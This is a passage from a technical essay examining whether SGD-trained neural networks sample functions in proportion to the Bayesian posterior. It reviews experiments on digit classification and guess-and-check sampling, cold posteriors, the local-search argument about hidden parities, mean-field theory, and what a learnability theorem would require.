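The XOR tree is a useful test for any proposed criterion of gradient-descent learnability. The criterion has to classify the tree as unlearnable when the bits are evenly distributed and the hidden subset is large, but as learnable when training uses a suitable curriculum of biased bits or labels for the intermediate gates. The circuit is the same in both cases, so the criterion can't depend on the circuit alone.

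One possible theorem is that SGD, training all layers together from ordinary random weights, learns a circuit in polynomial time if its gates can be ordered so that each gate's output correlates noticeably with the label once the network has learned the gates before it. The majority tree is a natural first case, since its correlations shrink only polynomially. A family of such circuits that SGD takes super-polynomial time to learn would be a counterexample. A converse would have to account for the parity that Barak and colleagues' deep network learned without any layer making progress by itself.

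## Whether trained networks follow the Bayesian posterior

The guarantees for random networks that fit the data would also apply to ordinary training if SGD reached each function with roughly its probability under the Bayesian posterior. Several groups have compared the two distributions and found a good match on some tasks and a poor match on others. The match also depends on the starting weights and on how the researchers approximated the posterior.

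### Two distributions over functions

For a given architecture, weight prior and training set S, the posterior probability P_B(f | S) of a function f is the fraction of weight settings fitting S, weighted by the prior, that compute f. The training probability P_SGD(f | S) is the chance that SGD ends at f, starting from weights drawn from the same prior. It depends on the same things as P_B, and also on the learning rate, batch size and stopping rule.

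Both are easy to work out for a single unit with two inputs, which outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training data are 00 → 0, 10 → 0 and 11 → 1. The two functions that fit are x1 AND x2, which gives 0 on the unseen input 01, and x2 alone, which gives 1. According to a calculation in a comment under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum summary of research on this question, AND fills 1/48 of the cube in which all three weights run from −1 to 1. The same kind of integral gives 2/48 for x2. The posterior is therefore 1/3 for AND and 2/3 for x2.

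Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss gives a different result. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training can continue long after the last error has gone. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weights of such a unit then converge in direction to the separating boundary with the widest margin. Here that boundary has w1 = 0, w2 = 2 and b = −1, up to scale, so long training always ends at x2. If training stops as soon as there are no errors, a run that starts at weights for AND stays there, so AND keeps some probability. In this example x2 is also the more probable function under the posterior, but long training never produces AND, which the posterior still gives some probability.

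### Evidence that SGD samples from the posterior

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) made an early comparison between SGD and the Bayesian posterior on Boolean functions. Two variants of SGD found individual functions with probabilities close to the posterior's, though the paper also discusses cases where SGD may diverge from it.

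The largest comparison is by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Their main task was classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They defined a function by its answers on the test images, so about 1.3 × 10^30 functions fit any training set. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times, stopping each run at the first pass through the data with no training errors. Drawing random weights until they fit all 10,000 images is infeasible, so for the posterior they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network.

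The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Bayesian posterior, and a function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two samples shared 913 functions, which covered 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, with a recurrent network on film reviews, and with four other optimisers. The agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

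They explain the match by the sizes of the regions in weight space that produce each function. If one function's region is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, SGD probably also reaches it from more starting points. This heuristic should fail when the regions are closer in size, and it did fail when they randomised 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less concentrated. SGD's test error was then 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and the functions found in both samples accounted for only 24.3% of SGD's probability.

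The agreement on clean labels is less surprising than the 10^30 possible functions suggest. Each network got about two of the 100 test images wrong, and errors on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a whole list of answers is then about the product of 100 separate probabilities, so the two distributions match if SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same few images, as many reasonable classifiers might. The test is still informative, because training under the neural tangent kernel gave an error of 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process, yet the functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability. A larger test set would be a harder test, but doubling it roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so 200 images would take about 10^12 runs.

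The Gaussian process is a more serious limitation, because it can't learn features. The experiment shows that SGD behaves much like a learner with fixed features when classifying digits as even or odd. SGD could not behave this way on a staircase function, which it should learn from far fewer examples than any kernel method needs.

Batch size and learning rate, which do not affect the posterior, also changed the results. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, the error was 1.13% with batches of 32 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. That is fair when explaining why the network does so much better than guessing, but an engineer would care about an error rate that more than doubles.

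### Drawing random networks until one fits

With very small training sets, researchers can sample the posterior of a finite network directly, by guess and check. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, did this with small image classifiers and found test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that generalisation doesn't need a special property of gradient descent. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well fill more space than those that generalise badly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* points out that this predicts much the same as the hypothesis that SGD samples from the posterior, because engineers usually draw the initial weights from a uniform or Gaussian distribution.

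*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced the close match between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the weights much larger than usual. Large weights produce large outputs. Once an output has the right sign and a size of 10, the slope of the logistic loss is only about 0.00005, so SGD practically stops and leaves the boundary close to the training examples. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD rose to 96.3%. Guess and check hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its answers.

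They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit the data, but further training raised nearly all of them to about the accuracy that SGD reaches from ordinary starting weights. So on this task, networks as accurate as SGD's make up only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the data.

Varying the size of the network helped to separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture. As width increased, SGD's accuracy rose, while guess and check's accuracy and the chance that a random network fits both stayed about level. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found boundaries with wider margins in wider networks. Extra depth made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, which they attribute to the architecture. Theoretical results partly differ. For matrix factorisation, a standard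 simplified model of a deep network, mathematicians have proved that guess and check gets worse with width, where gradient descent outperforms it, but improves with depth.

These experiments used at most 32 training images, because a random yes-or-no classifier fits 32 labels only about once in four billion draws. Yang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this limit by using methods from molecular dynamics to estimate the volume of weight space at each level of test performance. They used much more data, and in many of their models the typical network that fit the training data did at least as well on test data as a network trained with carefully tuned SGD.

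Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile the two results by studying training sets of intermediate size. They applied the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics to networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. The algorithm takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk avoids combinations with high estimates, and each visit raises that combination's estimate. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are correct up to a constant factor. The longest run took 645 hours.

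The table gives test accuracy for the basic network, comparing the most common accuracy among random fitting networks with full-batch gradient descent.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: trained | Clothing: random | Clothing: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data. They compared three networks on two datasets, with and without random batches. In percentage points, the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all twelve comparisons, although it grew between 300 and 600 in four of them. The ratio of errors rose on one dataset and fell on the other. On digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at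 600, while on clothing the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The other two networks also had a rising ratio on digits and a falling one on clothing. The trend may therefore hold only for some data, and 600 images is far fewer than the 10,000 in Mingard and colleagues' experiment. Training weights that can only be −1 or 1 also requires a modified form of gradient descent, which may have biases of its own.

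### Cold posteriors

For larger networks and datasets, the usual way to sample a posterior is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added to the weights at every step. Let U(w) be the total training loss of the weights w minus the logarithm of their prior density. With small steps and enough time, the method visits w with probability proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), where the temperature T sets the amount of noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) explains that T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. The chance of ending near a minimum then depends on the volume of weights with low U around it, so the method can be more likely to end near a broad minimum than near a slightly deeper narrow one.

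In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues sampled image and text networks with a method of this kind and found that the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than ordinary SGD. Lowering the temperature well below 1 improved predictions, a finding that became known as the cold posterior effect. If the model and the prior were right, there would be no reason to lower the temperature. Hänni mentions the result in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* as possible evidence that Bayesian neural networks generalise worse than networks trained with SGD, but does not endorse that conclusion.

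Later work mostly attributes the effect to a wrong model of the data. Laurence Aitchison pointed to how datasets are built. Suppose people keep an image only when three labellers agree on its label. If a model gives that label probability p for one labeller, the probability that all three choose it is p³. Using p instead counts only a third of the evidence in each label, and lowering the temperature of the likelihood term to 1/3 corrects this. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a much more accurate sampler that processed the whole training set at every step. They found little sign of the effect when they did not train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, which make the number of independent examples unclear. In 2024 Yijie Zhang and colleagues proved that a wrong prior or a wrong model of the labels causes the effect only when the posterior at T = 1 underfits.

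The effect is therefore weak evidence that Bayesian networks generalise badly. The repaired results don't show that SGD follows the posterior either. Izmailov and colleagues' Bayesian predictions beat SGD on ordinary test images and did worse on corrupted ones, but each prediction was an average over many networks, and averaging helps by itself. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. P_SGD describes a single trained network, so it should be compared with a single draw from the posterior.

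Hänni also doubts this whole line of evidence. He suspects that a sampler run for any practical length of time on a network of practical size would move from its starting point to a nearby maximum of the likelihood and stay there. It would then resemble SGD more than true Bayesian learning, and its good predictions would be little evidence about the posterior.

### The argument from local search

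Hänni and Vaintrob's main objection in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* doesn't depend on any of these measurements. It has four steps.

1. A Bayesian learner weighs a function by the share of weight space that computes it. Whether small improvements lead there from a typical starting point makes no difference.
2. SGD moves through small improvements, so it can reach a function only if there is what Vaintrob calls a "learning story" connecting it to a typical starting point.
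3. For some targets, the posterior concentrates on a solution that has no learning story. A large hidden parity is the standard example.
4. The two learners are therefore different in general, and the volume of weight space alone can't explain what training finds.

The first step is just the definition of the posterior. The second is true of ordinary networks, but not of networks designed to run Gaussian elimination under SGD.

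The third step holds for the mean-field prior of Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem but not for the Gaussian process, which can't learn large parities either. The results of Mingard and colleagues, who used the Gaussian process as their posterior, are therefore compatible with the argument. Zach Furman adds pseudorandom functions as a second example in the comments under his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026).

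Bushnaq agreed that what SGD can find is a massive part of what a network learns, and called his slides a "0-th order toy story". But he resisted a broader version of the point. Hänni had compared SGD with evolution, which struggles to invent the wheel even though the idea is simple and people can find it by thinking. Bushnaq replied that a learner can move locally from one second to the next and still travel far over longer periods, because what it has already learned determines which problem it tries next. For example, someone designing a car might first work on wheels that turn without an engine.

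### How far parity represents ordinary tasks

The argument proves that the learners differ on some targets. Vaintrob makes the stronger claim that the solution the true Bayesian prior predicts is not learnable "in any interesting real-world context". Nobody has proved this, and parity is too extreme a case to be a good guide to how often it happens. Unlike parities, ordinary images contain many partial clues to the label. A linear classifier gets roughly nine in ten handwritten digits right, so the first gradients carry plenty of information.

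Some tasks lie in between. A comment under Furman's essay describes an experiment in which the label was the XOR of k simple judgements about images. Training on the final label alone stalled at around k = 4, but training with a label for each judgement worked up to about k = 20. Each judgement was an ordinary vision task, and only combining them was hard. Long calculations and many-step deductions may have similar parts, where a wrong intermediate result makes the final answer useless as a training signal.

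Vaintrob also expects trained networks to overcome such obstacles. He writes that a network that has concepts of language and logic can solve parity in polynomial time, by a more elaborate method than the one most probable under the posterior. It would compute the same function in a different way internally, so experiments that compare only test answers, as nearly all of the ones above do, couldn't detect the difference.

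Peleg and Hein found the opposite difference on 16 digits. SGD beat the posterior by more than 13 percentage points, and no solution was out of its reach. Wider margins give a reason to expect this result, but the local-search argument does not. Any account of how SGD departs from the posterior has to cover both kinds of case.

### Local preferences and paths between programs

Vaintrob suggests applying the prior's preference to small modifications of what the network already computes, so that training picks the most efficient of these rather than the most efficient solution overall. Efficiency here includes how much freedom the weights have left, which the learning coefficient measures. The result would depend on the whole history of training. He expects training to find solutions that are more modular than the best ones, because separate parts can improve independently and gradient descent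 can later edit a crude modular algorithm into a better one.

To make a theory of this, someone would have to define a small modification. Distance in weight space isn't enough, since swapping two neurons moves the weights a long way without changing the function. The general idea fits a recent observation that so many weight settings near those of large pretrained models improve a given task that trying random changes and combining the best can compete with gradient methods. Volume may still be a decent guide near a good starting point. History seems not to matter in Peleg and Hein's restarts, where SGD reached similar accuracy whether it started from random weights or from a solution that already fit the training images but generalised poorly, though 16 images leave little room for a long history.

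Furman's essay proposes a related hypothesis, that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs built from reusable parts. The clearest example is a small transformer trained on about 30% of the possible sums in addition modulo 113. It first memorises them, and much later, under weight decay, its test accuracy jumps to nearly perfect. By then the network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. This shows what a network can learn, but it does not explain how gradient descent avoids the exponential search that makes Solomonoff induction useless in practice.

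Furman suggests that whether training gets stuck depends on which straight or nearly straight paths between functions the parameter-function map provides. The squared error is a convex function of a network's outputs, so if the outputs moved in a straight line from those of the current function to those of a better one, the error would never rise above its starting value. Along the straight path f_s = (1 − s)·f_0 + s·f* from the current function f_0 to the target f*, for example, the error falls as (1 − s)². He conjectures that programs with shared parts are close together in terms of such paths, and that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones.

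Parity is consistent with Furman's claim that the obstacle lies in the parameter-function map. The error falls steadily along the straight path from the zero function to a parity, and a network with a unit that already computes the parity can follow this path by raising one output weight. With typical initial weights, a network has no such unit, and hardly any small change in its weights moves its outputs in that direction. For a staircase function, the map does provide the steps. But Furman does not define a program inside a network with continuous weights, or what would make two programs adjacent. He writes that a sharp boundary between programs seems impossible, because the network's behaviour changes smoothly as the weights do.

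Furman also argues that details of the optimiser are probably secondary to the parameter-function map and the loss, though he says the argument isn't airtight. Peleg and Hein's experiment is hard to reconcile with a strong version of it. With the same map and loss in every run, changing only the size of the initial weights took SGD from 83.6% to 96.3%.

### Many weak circuits added together

Networks that learn group operations suggest a more concrete replacement for the prior. A group operation is a rule, like addition modulo 113, that combines two elements of a set into a third. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Hänni describes a picture that Vaintrob, Louis Jaburi and others were developing in 2024, in which the trained network contains many small circuits. Each circuit maps the two inputs into some smaller algebraic object, multiplies them there and maps the result back.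 A single circuit is only slightly better than chance, but the network adds up enough of them for the signal to exceed the noise.

Addition modulo 113 shows how the adding up works. A circuit with frequency k gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2π·k·(a + b − c)/113).

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise would confuse them. In circuits with other frequencies, different wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With ten frequencies, the correct answer scores 10, while wrong answers' scores are spread around zero with a typical size of about 2.2.

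Hänni compares this to Solomonoff induction, which also runs every program that has survived so far and combines their predictions. Training would correspond to selecting the surviving programs. If the circuits were independent draws from a known distribution, that distribution would predict what training finds. He expects this prediction to need corrections because the network may select circuits that compensate for each other's weaknesses, which would make the total error vary less across inputs than it would with independent draws. He presents all of this as plausible on a surface understanding.

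This idea can be tested by training many networks and measuring how often particular pairs of frequencies appear together. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, which give about 3.8 million possible sets of five. All frequencies are equivalent before training, so each should appear equally often over many runs, whatever the theory. Selection for complementary circuits would make some pairs more common than others, whereas independent draws would not. It's less clear what the circuits would be for a task with less symmetry.

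### Mean-field theories of training

A third approach derives the result of training from the equations that govern it. In a network with one hidden layer and mean-field scaling, each neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons only through the network's output. As the width goes to infinity, chance differences between neurons average out, and the distribution of neurons follows a deterministic equation.

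Adding weight decay and random noise connects this theory to the posterior. The density of neurons with weights θ then settles at

ρ(θ) proportional to p(θ)·exp(−b·D(θ)),

where p is the prior for a single neuron, b sets the balance between data and noise, and D(θ) is the rate at which the training error rises if the network gets slightly more neurons of type θ. This is also the distribution of neurons in a Bayesian network of infinite width with the mean-field scaling, if the learner trusts its data more as the width grows, as Vaintrob and Hänni's does. In this setting noisy training does converge to the Bayesian posterior.

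In 2023, Taiji Suzuki and colleagues studied noisy training on parities of k bits hidden among d. They proved that the number of examples needed grows as a power of d whose exponent doesn't depend on k, which kernel methods can't achieve. But the numbers of neurons and steps in their proof grow exponentially with d. The lower bounds for hidden parity suggest that no better proof could make the time polynomial when k is large. If so, Bushnaq and his critics disagree largely about time. Noisy training would eventually sample from the posterior, but on a hard enough target this would take impractically long.

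For deeper networks, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived equations in 2022 that describe feature learning at infinite width. The equations track how similar the network's internal responses to any two inputs are, in every layer and at every pair of training times. Solving them takes a lot of computation because they involve every pair of examples and every pair of steps, and using them to predict which targets a network will learn is harder still.

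A deterministic limit also leaves out the variation between runs. With the mean-field scaling, an infinitely wide network starts with an output of zero, and without added randomness every run on the same data ends at the same function. Mingard and colleagues' networks, which had 1,024 units per layer and used the more common scaling, reached more than 900 different functions across runs. To predict P_SGD and not only its average behaviour, a mean-field theory would have to include finite-width fluctuations.

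### The form a theorem would take

The general aim is to find a distribution over functions, Q(f | S), that can be computed from the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser's settings and the data, and that gives each function about the probability that training finds it. To be useful, Q must also be simple enough to analyse in advance, as the posterior is when counting circuits gives a bound on its error. Without this requirement, it would be enough to run the training many times and record the results.

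Carrying over the Bayesian guarantees would take much less than an accurate Q. Call a function bad if its error is above ε, and suppose that for every bad function

P_SGD(f | S) ≤ C·P_B(f | S).

SGD then ends at a bad function at most C times as often as the posterior would pick one. In the guess-and-check lemma, the posterior probability of bad functions shrinks like e^(−εN), where N is the number of examples and ε is the allowed error. The factor C therefore adds only about (ln C)/ε to the number of examples needed. If C is ten billion and ε is 1%, that is about 2,300 more examples.

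This tolerance is generous, but existing experiments can't confirm that SGD stays within it. About 2% of SGD's probability on the digits fell on functions that never appeared among a million posterior samples, so the measurements put no upper limit on C. For a large hidden parity and a prior that favours small circuits, no fixed C works, because ln C must grow in proportion to the number of examples for as long as SGD keeps failing.

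No one has yet proved, for any broad class of targets, that ln C stays polynomial in the size of the target's circuit when a standard network is trained with ordinary SGD. Staircases are a natural place to start, since researchers already understand the steps by which gradient descent learns them. A counterexample relevant to practice would be an everyday task, with no hidden parity or cryptography, on which random networks that fit the training data predict well but networks trained by SGD don't.

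Proposals for Q could start with the 16-weight network on three bits. Only eight functions fit its five training examples, so a computer can estimate both distributions by drawing weights and running SGD a few million times. A proposed Q would have to predict how the eight probabilities change with the size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the stopping rule. The posterior formula doesn't account correctly for any of these when it uses the starting distribution alone.
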